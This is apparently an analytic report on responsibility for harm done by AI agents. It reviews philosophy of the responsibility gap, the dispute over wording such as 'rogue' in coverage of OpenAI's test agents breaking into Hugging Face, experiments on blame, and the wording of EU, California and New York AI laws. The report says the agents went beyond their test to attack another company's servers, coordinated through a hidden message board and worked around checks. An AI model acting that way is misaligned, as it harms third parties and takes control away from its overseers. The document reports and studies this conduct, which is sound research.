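Matthias imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. He also imagined an office elevator that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias thought the manufacturer could not justly be held responsible for the elevator's failure. He conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers, but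 he treated that as a separate issue.

Critics of OpenAI mostly object to its decisions to run the agents without monitors and to resume the tests after a warning. OpenAI controlled both decisions, even though few critics think anyone there chose Hugging Face as a target. Matthias also wrote that the creator of a system that learns by trial and error must explicitly permit errors, or the system cannot improve. Permitting errors is a decision, and other people can ask whether it was made carefully.

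In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI identifies them correctly and has a reason for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, so Sparrow asked whom they could charge when an AI did it.

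Sparrow thought the programmers might have done careful work and warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people. Blaming them for its later choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thought blaming the officer became unfair once the weapon really chose its own targets. And no one could punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but cannot fully answer for what they do.

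Sparrow's argument relies on the premise that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. He barely defends this premise. The drunk lorry driver acted autonomously, and the firm was responsible too. Sparrow could reply that the firm was responsible for its own carelessness and not for the driver's act. That is true, but an AI company can be responsible for its own carelessness in the same way, and its critics want to hold the careless company responsible.

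The premise also requires a strong kind of autonomy. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) notes that engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers who follow Kant reserve the word for beings that can choose their own moral principles. Sparrow's use of the word was much closer to the philosophers', since he meant an agent that has in some way chosen its own ends. He wrote that weapons that merely pursue a target without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. A company therefore cannot sell a product as autonomous in the engineers' sense and then claim an excuse that depends on the philosophers' sense.

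Sparrow concluded from the gap that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be able to answer for every death in a just war. An army that used them anyway would be doing wrong, and the gap would not excuse it. A company that wants to use the gap as an excuse would find more support in Matthias, who thought society could not do without learning machines. But he meant such machines in general, and a company could rarely show that society needed a particular test on a particular day.

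A small gap in responsibility remains, because a careful company might build a well-tested system that does harm of a kind nobody expected. Such cases could be treated like Matthias's example of a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, where nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. The company that built the AI system might still have to explain what happened.

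### Answers to the gap argument

Some philosophers close the gap by denying that computers are moral agents, and others accept that machines act but keep people in charge of them. Deborah Johnson took the first approach in *Computer systems* (2006). She used the standard account of action, in which an agent must have beliefs, desires and an intention to act, these must cause outward behaviour, and the behaviour must affect someone whom it can help or harm. She thought computers could meet every condition except having mental states, in particular an intention that arises from freedom.

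But Johnson thought that computers, unlike rocks, were not morally neutral, because people make and install them for a purpose, which remains part of the machine while it runs. She wanted people to judge the designer, the machine and the user together. Her view fits systems that do what their designers intended better than it fits the message board inside OpenAI's software service, which nobody intended. She could reply that OpenAI did intend the persistence and collaboration that produced the board.

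She also argued that computers will remain products of human decisions no matter how independent they become. That alone doesn't show that people stay responsible for what computers do, since children are also products of their parents' decisions. But children grow up and take over responsibility for themselves, which no AI system has done.

In 2018, the philosopher Sven Nyholm accepted that self-driving cars and military robots act as agents in a limited sense. He argued that they resemble junior members of a team, because they pursue goals that people set and defer to people who can stop or correct them. He concluded that finding out who is responsible means asking who is in charge. Depending on the car, that might be a driver whose job is to supervise it or a company that monitors its cars and updates their software. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* gave Sparrow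 a similar answer, placing autonomous weapons within the military chain of command.

This works less well when nobody is supervising, as in OpenAI's hacking test. But people set the test up that way, and they are still responsible for that decision, just as a night-shift manager would be if he sent all the supervisors home.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed separating accountability from responsibility. They argued that an artificial agent can be the source of a harm and so be "accountable" for it, which means that people may repair, restrict or delete the agent. They also argued that the agent is not responsible, because responsibility requires intentions and other mental states. Their sense of "accountable" is weaker than the one people apply to officials, who must explain themselves to somebody. But the separation is useful, because engineers can say that an agent did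 something and fix it while somebody else asks which people deserve blame.

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, objected that describing a computer without mentioning the people behind it can be dangerous. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had this limitation because it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. It was a good account of the agents but would have been a bad basis, on its own, for deciding who was to blame.

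### Companies are not people either

Christian List, a philosopher who studies group decisions, pointed out in 2021 that people already deal with powerful agents that aren't human. A company has goals, makes decisions and can break its promises, and people hold it responsible even when no single employee intended what it did.

A badly run organization can make it hard to blame anyone inside it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An inquiry found failures in the company's design, monitoring and safety procedures. Prosecutors charged seven employees with manslaughter, but the judge threw out the case. Ships had sailed with open doors before, but the company communicated so badly that nobody could prove the defendants knew. The scattered warnings inside OpenAI could make it similarly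 hard to blame individuals there.

List thought that AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents in their own right, as companies do. He suggested that, until then, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability.

The comparison with companies counts against the idea that holding one party responsible makes others less responsible. Holding the ferry company responsible would not have cleared a director who had ignored warnings about the doors. Where company law protects people, for instance by limiting what shareholders can lose, legislators chose to protect them, and they could decline to do the same for the owners of AI systems. The comparison doesn't show that today's AI systems are responsible for anything. A company owns money that a court can take, and it can change its policies in response to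 criticism. An AI agent has no money of its own, and its developer has to retrain it to change its behavior.

### The intentional stance

Whether people need to describe AI systems as agents at all is a separate question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. People can use physics to predict where a dropped stone will land. They can use knowledge of an alarm clock's design to predict that it will ring at the set time. Or they can ask what something would do if it had certain beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance.

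His standard example was a chess program. Nobody could work out its next move from the voltages in its chips, and even its programmers would struggle to work it out from the code. But a player who assumes that the program knows the rules and wants to win will often guess the move. The same method works on a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, but it adds nothing to a description of the thermostat's switch.

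Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers disagree and think beliefs require something more, such as consciousness. People can use the intentional stance without settling that question, and using it doesn't commit them to blaming the system. A chess player can say that the program is after her queen without holding it morally responsible for the capture. In 2023, Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* that companies should be liable when their AI systems pass themselves off as people.

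Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* applies Dennett's test to AI agents and recommends weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict what an agent will do. Strong anthropomorphism treats the agent as human in every respect, which can make people overestimate or underestimate it. For example, someone might reason that an AI wouldn't go to such lengths for a stupid test because no human would, but OpenAI's agents did.

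### The dispute over Patel's account

The Hugging Face attack turned this into a public argument. On 29 August 2026, three days after the two official reports, Patel (2026) retold the story in what he called plain English in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. In his version, three secret "civilizations" of agents rose and fell inside OpenAI's systems, and agents "became giddy with excitement" when they found one another. He compared the agent that opened the message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. The Korea Times noted that he called other agents "brave comrades".

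The next day the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed Seth's post and reprinted the core of it. Seth wrote that agents do not feel, think, assume or want anything, and cannot die because they were never alive. He argued that language implying otherwise distracts people from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, makes them misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Marcus also quoted the investor Jared Kubin, who pointed out that the "civilizations" consisted of text files and directory names on a shared drive.

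Patel replied in an addendum, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, that he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization. He also wrote that he saw no value in avoiding words such as "intention" and "motivation" when the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

This reply answers only part of Seth's objection. It supports describing the agents as having goals and cooperating, but it doesn't show that they felt giddy or that ending a run resembles a death. The agents did use capitals and write about sacrifice, but we would expect that from a model trained on human writing, whether or not it felt anything. Patel could have written that some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the rest, which would have given readers the same facts with less drama.

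Seth also went too far in rejecting "assume" and "want" along with "feel" and "die". The agents spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist, and the simplest explanation is that they expected one. Seth compared agents following their code to water flowing down a slope, but water does not detour around an imaginary dam. One could write instead that the model generated text predicting a check and then acted consistently with that text. That is accurate but longer, and it still describes something like an expectation.

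*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that human terms are also better for predicting what agents do. People who think of agents as roughly human-like would expect some to lead, some to follow and some to refuse, whereas people who think of them as mere programs need a new theory for each of these. Goedecke may overstate his case, since such behaviour is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. But he makes a good point that people say Amazon "wants" something even if no individual there does, without supposing that Amazon has feelings. Critics who object to "the agents wanted" are usually happy to write "OpenAI wanted".

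People describing what AI agents did can leave out words for feelings without losing accuracy. They can also avoid words for goals and expectations, but only by using clumsier ones. They still need verbs such as "copied" and "posted", because the agents did those things and no employee did.

Several critics cared most about blame. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that talk of what the model wanted "points attention at the wrong problem", because AI companies are in a race and security slows them down. Matthew Kenney argued that such language shifts blame from the company "to some abstract entity", as Hurley reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026). Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, answered that too little anthropomorphism is also dangerous, because people who regard these systems as tools will think them more passive and stupid than they are. People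 who make that mistake might not guard the systems closely enough.

Patel's article criticizes OpenAI, contrary to the charge that he excused it. He called AI training "kinda sloppy" and wrote that OpenAI "seems to have gotten lazy" about its marking program. But he also wrote that when OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July, it did not realize that agents were using it to communicate, and he left out that on-call staff had identified the message board in June. That omission makes OpenAI look more ignorant than it was, and deleting "giddy" and "Alexander" would not have corrected it.

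People at OpenAI also disagreed about whether to describe AI in human terms. According to Hurley, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the temptation to do so understandable but insisted that the technology was a tool. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon argued that picturing people who live inside computers would prepare the public better. If human-like language reliably protected the company, Altman would probably encourage it.

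### When does an AI's agency reduce human responsibility?

An AI's agency matters to human responsibility when it affects what people could foresee or control. Suppose a hospital buys a well-tested scheduling agent and gives it access only to the appointments calendar. The agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about and uses it to delete patients' records. The hospital is hardly to blame. But it would be no more to blame if an ordinary software bug had deleted the records just as unexpectedly, so the hospital is excused because it could not have foreseen the deletion, not because the agent acted independently.

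If the hospital had known that the agent tended to look for ways around its limits, the agent's independence would be a reason to blame the hospital. This would be true even if AI systems became responsible agents, because the drunk lorry driver was a responsible agent and the firm was still careless. Sparrow added that a machine capable of real suffering would have moral claims on people, which would give them more duties.

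When an AI agent causes harm through its own choices, people are less responsible in the sense that they did not intend the harm. If the agents picked Hugging Face themselves, OpenAI did not attack another company on purpose, but it is just as open to a charge of negligence. The company would be guilty of a deliberate break-in if the agents had only done what it told them to do.

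## What do experiments show about whom people blame?

Even if blaming an AI system doesn't reduce the blame its makers deserve, it might lead readers to blame them less. Critics of the terms "rogue" and "misaligned" predict that it will. Psychologists test this kind of prediction by giving people a short story about an AI system that causes harm, changing a detail for some of them, and asking everyone who was responsible. The experiments closest to this dispute change how human or how independent the AI sounds. The results depend heavily on whom participants were asked to judge and how they recorded their judgements.

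### An AI artist as a tool or an agent

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate, after advertising it as the work of an algorithm. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected and printed the image. The collective had apparently reused code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, who received none of the money.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment based on the case with about 320 people. Some read a story in which a human artist used an AI as a tool, while others read one in which the AI was the artist and acted independently. The story ended either with a sale at a prestigious auction or with a fine for breach of copyright.

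Participants rated how responsible the AI was, and how responsible each of these people were:

- the artist, who trained the algorithm on pictures
- the curator, who chose the final image
- the technologist, who created the learning algorithm
- the crowd, whose pictures the algorithm learned from

They also divided $400,000 in earnings or fines among the people.

When the AI sounded like an agent, participants held it more responsible and the artist less responsible, as the critics would expect. But they also held the technologist more responsible, and they shifted both earnings and fines from the artist to the technologist. Epstein now stresses credit. He warned in The Tech (2025), an MIT student newspaper, that humanizing AI takes credit from artists and gives it to the people who built the system, though in his results those people would also pay more of the fine.

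For an AI company, the prediction depends on whether it built the AI, ran it, or both. If a bank buys an AI agent and the agent loses customers' money, the bank corresponds to the artist and the developer to the technologist, so describing the agent as independent might reduce blame on the bank and increase it on the developer. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the experiment suggests that describing them as independent would have two opposite effects on how much people blame OpenAI, and it doesn't show which would be larger.

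The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The agent version used human terms for the AI and described it as doing more by itself. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that either difference could have caused the result.

### Ratings and shares

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, ran two experiments on blame, each comparing a plain AI with one that had a human name and personality.

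One experiment used stories about an AI that unfairly allocated vaccines and an AI that censored important news. Half of the 163 participants read about a humanlike AI. In the vaccine story, this AI was called Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants then rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

The other had 101 participants and a story about an AI that showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old. For half of them the AI was "Tony", who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. This time participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among five parties. The average results were:

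| Party | Rating out of 7, plain AI | Rating out of 7, humanlike AI | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6% | 10% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29% | 23% |
| Company's AI management team | Not asked | Not asked | 31% | 30% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11% | 11% |

On both measures, people blamed the AI more when it seemed human. When they rated blame separately, the company's rating rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance (plausible effects range from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83). When they divided the blame into shares, the company's share fell by about six percentage points.

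A company's share of the blame can fall even if nobody's opinion of it improves. When the average ratings in the first experiment are converted into shares, the company's share falls from 30.0% to 29.6% even though its rating rose, because the other parties' combined ratings rose by a larger percentage.

Joo thinks separate ratings may be the less accurate measure, because people who can give everybody a high score may not think hard about each party's role. But the two experiments also differed in their stories, their descriptions of the AI and their lists of parties, any of which could have affected the results. A better test would give everyone the same story and randomly assign each person one of the two measures.

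The fall in the company's share is also weak evidence by itself. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. Even as "Tony", the AI received 10% of the responsibility, less than half the company's share. Joo calls the finding an initial indication that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

Shares of blame are the better guide to how a jury might divide damages. Separate ratings better show whether people are angry with a company or want a regulator to punish it. A critic who says a word makes the public blame companies less needs evidence from separate ratings, because that claim is about anger.

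### The people who use AI

People sometimes blame a human less when there is an AI to blame, even when they rate the two separately and could blame both.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver approaching a junction in poor visibility while another car with priority came from the right. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the assistant was either on or off. Participants rated how far they agreed that each party was responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

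When the cars crashed, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible with the AI assistant on than with it off, and rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Most participants called the assistant a tool, so they could shift responsibility to an AI without thinking of it as a person.

Longin and colleagues then removed the AI label from the same story and gave it to 194 other people. They concluded that responsibility shifts only when AI is involved, which seems too strong. The driver's rating still differed by 17 points depending on whether the ordinary warning system was on. The confidence interval for that difference excluded zero, although the difference was not significant in their main statistical model. The study shows that an AI can reduce the blame people place on its user, but not how it affects blame for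 the company that made it, because the researchers did not ask about the car's manufacturer.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports a similar drop in blame for the user. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Fifty people rated the blame of each on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 and the user 45. In a later version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user did nothing different but received 28 for blame, down from 50 in a comparable group.

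Participants also blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct. When a human asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack the banks, participants rated the AI's blame at 74. When the roles were reversed, they rated the human's blame at 94.

People don't always excuse the user, however. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment in which 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore judged people who produced good or harmful text with or without a language model. British participants blamed people more for harmful text if it had been written with a language model. This might be because someone who has a machine write for them may seem careless or lazy, whereas a driver who relies on a warning system is trying to avoid a crash.

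Research on self-driving cars is also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports that Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, but that Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested.

### The developers

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer to the bank story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had never run the tests. About 80 people read each version.

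Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm in both, and judged it about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring them. Where the AI had chosen to hack the banks, they rated the developer and the AI as similarly important causes but blamed the AI more. When the story included the developer, people blamed the user less, but their judgements of the AI hardly changed.

This experiment changed the facts as well as the wording, since a developer that ignores a test result has done something wrong. But it is relevant to the critics' proposal that accounts of AI failures should include the company's decisions. Readers who learned about those decisions blamed the developer heavily, but they did not conclude that the AI had done nothing. If anyone was blamed less, it was the user, who had asked for money and then left the AI unsupervised.

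*Blaming the Machine* also mentions work by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected larger payments from developers.

### The companies

Consumer research comes closest to testing whether a company benefits when people attribute a mistake to its AI. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told 372 people that an investment firm had lost its customers' money through an error. The error came from a financial manager, an algorithm, or an algorithm called "Charles". Participants then rated the firm, with higher scores being better, and said how much of a possible $5 bonus they would donate to a food charity through the firm.

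| Source of the error | Opinion of the firm | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.25 | $2.05 |
| Algorithm called "Charles" | 3.74 | $1.60 |
| Financial manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |

Critics of words like "rogue" can point out that people judged the firm less harshly when an algorithm made the mistake than when a manager did. A company that can choose which mistake to talk about therefore has a reason to talk about the algorithm's. Defenders can point out that naming the algorithm "Charles" made people think worse of the firm and nearly cancelled this advantage.

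Srinivasan and Abi explain both results in the same way. In another of their studies, 251 people read about a faulty cruise control system in Fiat Chrysler's cars. They thought an algorithm was less able to form intentions and make decisions than employees, held it less responsible, and were less annoyed with the brand. When an algorithm seems more human, people hold it more responsible and therefore judge the company that used it more harshly, which is the opposite of what the critics predict.

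Calling an AI "rogue" may have both effects, because the word puts a machine in the place of employees and makes the machine sound human. The figures for "Charles" suggest that the effects might roughly cancel out. But unlike "rogue", a name doesn't imply disobedience. People may forgive an employer whose employee broke the rules, and they might treat a company with a disobedient AI the same way.

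The advantage of blaming an algorithm also disappeared when the algorithm used machine learning. Srinivasan and Abi told 310 people that Twitter had shown its users offensive tweets. Their opinions of Twitter averaged 4.76 when an ordinary algorithm was at fault, 4.21 when a machine learning algorithm was, and 4.20 when employees were. Today's AI agents all depend on machine learning, so their makers may get little of this leniency.

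The type of task also mattered. In one study, 400 people judged a university that had wrongly rejected Asian American applicants. If the mistake concerned test scores, they thought better of the university when an algorithm had made it, but they thought worse of the university if the algorithm's mistake concerned personality, perhaps because they felt that a machine should not judge personality at all.

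In a final study, 368 people read that Fiat Chrysler would prevent further errors through more supervision by either managers or technology. After an algorithm's error, they preferred the company when it promised supervision by technology, by 4.71 to 4.13. Srinivasan and Abi advise marketers not to publicize human supervision after an algorithm fails. That gives a company a commercial reason to leave people out of its account of an error, though it doesn't show that any AI company has followed the advice.

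Someone can think well of a company overall and still blame it. When researchers have asked about blame directly, people seem quite willing to blame companies. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), by Stuart and Kneer, compared a person, a company and a robot that made the same decision. People blamed the company almost exactly as much as the person, and blamed the robot somewhat less. They also blamed the robot less when its decision led to harm than when it did not, whereas a bad outcome usually makes people blame humans more. Similarly, Longin and colleagues found that people gave the warning system much more credit when a crash was avoided than responsibility when one happened.

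### When the AI can't be at fault

Courts don't let juries assign fault to an AI system, so jurors who want to blame one have to assign that blame elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine* tested where they assign it, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in one or more of their stories. They did so most often in the stories about the manuscript and the data, where the company that deployed the AI had contributed to the harm. One juror in the data story reasoned as critics fear, giving the AI 65% of the fault and declining to blame the company separately "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror saw the same facts differently, writing of the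 AI that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the 100% again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because the remaining shares still have to add up to 100%. Only 26 of 95 answers raised the user's or the victim's share by more than a proportional increase for everyone would have. In one of those 26, the juror raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and cut the deployer's from 40% to 30%.

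So blaming an AI can cost a victim money, at least where shares of fault must add up to 100%. The experiment offers little evidence that jurors blame AI because it is described in humanlike terms. Jurors who thought of the AI systems in their own lives as more capable of planning or feeling were barely more likely to blame the AI in the stories (correlations of about 0.1). But the researchers did not vary how the stories described the AI, so they could not test the effect of a particular word.

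### The experiment that is missing

Only three of these studies changed how humanlike or agentlike an AI sounded. Their results, sorted by the party that people judged and by the measure, are these:

| Party judged | Separate ratings | Shares of a fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| User of the AI | Epstein and colleagues: the artist's responsibility fell | Epstein and colleagues: the artist's share of the money fell |
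| Person who built it | Epstein and colleagues: the technologist's responsibility rose. Joo: no clear change for the programmer | Epstein and colleagues: the technologist's share rose. Joo: no clear change for the programmer |
| Company | Joo: no clear change. Srinivasan and Abi: opinion of the firm got worse | Joo: the company's share fell from 29% to 23% |

The critics' prediction about companies holds only where people had to divide up 100% of the blame. It might still be true of "rogue", because none of these experiments used that word or "misaligned", so none compared either word with an account of the same event that put the company's decisions first. Opinion polls about the Hugging Face break-in could not settle the question, because respondents have read different reports and may already have disliked OpenAI.

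An experiment could settle much of this question. Participants would read a news report about an invented company whose AI agents break into another firm during a test. Three groups would read about "rogue agents", "misaligned agents" or "the company's agents", and a fourth would read a version in which the company is the subject of every important sentence. Half of each group would also learn that staff had seen warnings and nobody had switched on the monitors.

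The last step is essential because an account centred on the company usually contains more facts about it, and readers may blame the company more because of those facts, not the grammar. If "rogue" led even readers who knew about the warnings to blame the company less, the critics would be right about the word. If it had this effect only on readers who had not heard of the warnings, reporters could keep the word and mention the warnings. If "misaligned" led readers to blame the company more, or had no effect while "rogue" reduced blame, the defenders would be right to treat the two words differently.

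Some participants would rate the AI, the engineers, the executives and the company separately, and others would divide 100% of the blame among them. Everyone would also say whether the company should have seen the harm coming, because "rogue" might shift blame mainly by making the event sound like a surprise. They would also choose what an official inquiry should look into first, the issue that most worries Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues.

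The experiment would need to be larger than most of those done so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on blame of the company as large as Joo's, researchers would need about 140 people per version, while Joo had about 50. If the real effect were half as large, they would need about 550 per version. Participants would also read only one report, once, whereas the public sees headlines for months and often reads nothing more. A version that showed people only a headline would be easy to add and might matter more than the others.

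## How do laws and official reports word AI autonomy, and who bears the duties?

A company has a legal duty only if lawmakers or judges have imposed one. If words such as "rogue" shift duties away from companies, the texts that create those duties should show some sign of it. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee used the word in the title of a 2026 hearing, *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*, which describes the agents as the attackers. But the drafters of the main AI statutes in the European Union, California and New York avoided "rogue" and wrote about "autonomy", "control" and "human oversight".

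### Who does the harm, and who has the duty?

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the systems covered by the EU's AI Act as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". "Designed" implies a designer, and the article defines a provider as the person or organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its authority. A serious incident can begin with the "malfunctioning of an AI system", but the Act places its duties on providers and deployers, which can only be people or organisations. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the largest risks and report serious incidents.

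The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) shows providers of such models one way to meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. The Code's list of tendencies that can make a model dangerous comes closest to the disputed vocabulary. It includes "misalignment with human intent", "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. A separate list covers things that companies largely decide, such as how to release a model, how much human oversight to keep and how well to secure the infrastructure.

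The Code defines loss of control as a risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This mentions people only as the ones who lose control, and it applies equally to a company that gave up control by switching off its monitors and one whose careful precautions failed. The duties are much more specific. A company can satisfy the Code by giving a board committee oversight of the risks, making executives such as the head of research responsible for managing them, and having another executive, who doesn't run the research or product business, monitor the work.

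In California, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, which developers train with very large amounts of computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must do one of three things:

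- give expert-level help with a biological, chemical or similar weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under the definition, the developer's conduct creates the risk and the model's conduct turns it into harm, whereas most public accounts of AI failures mention only one of the two.

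The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

International statements are vaguer. Before the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named the risks as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU then warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that identifies neither a machine nor a company as the actor. The signatories also wrote that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but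 the declaration isn't binding.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments, describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It reviews evidence and does not recommend policies, so it assigns no duties.

| Text | Wording of the harm | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from the European Commission | "malfunctioning of an AI system" | The provider or deployer, a "natural or legal person" or public body |
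| Code of Practice, from the European Commission | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | "Signatories", which are companies |
| SB 53, from the California Legislature | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "A frontier developer shall report any critical safety incident" |
| RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate | A model's "conduct with no meaningful human oversight" | "A large frontier developer shall write, implement, comply with" a safety framework |
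| Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control" | Developers, who have a "particularly strong responsibility" that no one can enforce |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operating outside anyone's control | Nobody |

Several of these texts describe harm done by an AI system, but none places a duty on the system itself. The wording could still cause a problem, because how a text describes the harm also determines when a company's duty begins.

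### When autonomy widens the duty

Crimes such as theft usually require a person who meant to commit them. If an AI agent empties bank accounts and nobody told it to, a company could argue that no theft took place. California's legislators ruled out that argument under SB 53 by asking whether the act would be a crime if a human had committed it. The lack of human control is part of what brings the case within the law.

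New York's legislators went further in the first version of their law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). A developer was answerable for harm that another person inflicted with its model only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented the harm. These conditions did not apply to harm done by the model acting alone. A developer would therefore have found it easier to avoid responsibility for a criminal's misuse of its model than for the model's own actions.

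This reverses the incentive that critics describe. A company that tells reporters its agents slipped out of its control has described something SB 53 covers. To stay outside the law, its lawyers might prefer to say that staff were in control throughout, which would be awkward after an attack on someone else's servers.

The words "foreseeable" and "meaningful" in the definition could still help a careless company. A company might call an unusual failure unforeseeable, though that is harder to argue about agents breaking out of a test now that it has happened at several companies. And if the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff in June not to stop the tests counts as meaningful human oversight, a later cyberattack might fall outside the clause on unsupervised conduct because people had been watching and let it go on. A court would probably resist that result, and the clause on evading control might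 apply anyway. But the legislators could have avoided the problem by covering cyberattacks by a model whether or not anyone was supervising it.

"Loss of control" is another uncertain trigger. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term appears in SB 53, the EU Code and a federal bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. The EU Code defines it but SB 53 does not, so a Californian company and its regulator could disagree about whether control had been lost or only interrupted for a few days. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that governments lack a common framework for analysing such risks.

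### When a careless company has nothing to report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that causes death or injury. Even if nobody is hurt, it also covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to bring out the behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

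The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack by unsupervised agents, almost exactly the conduct the legislators had described. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

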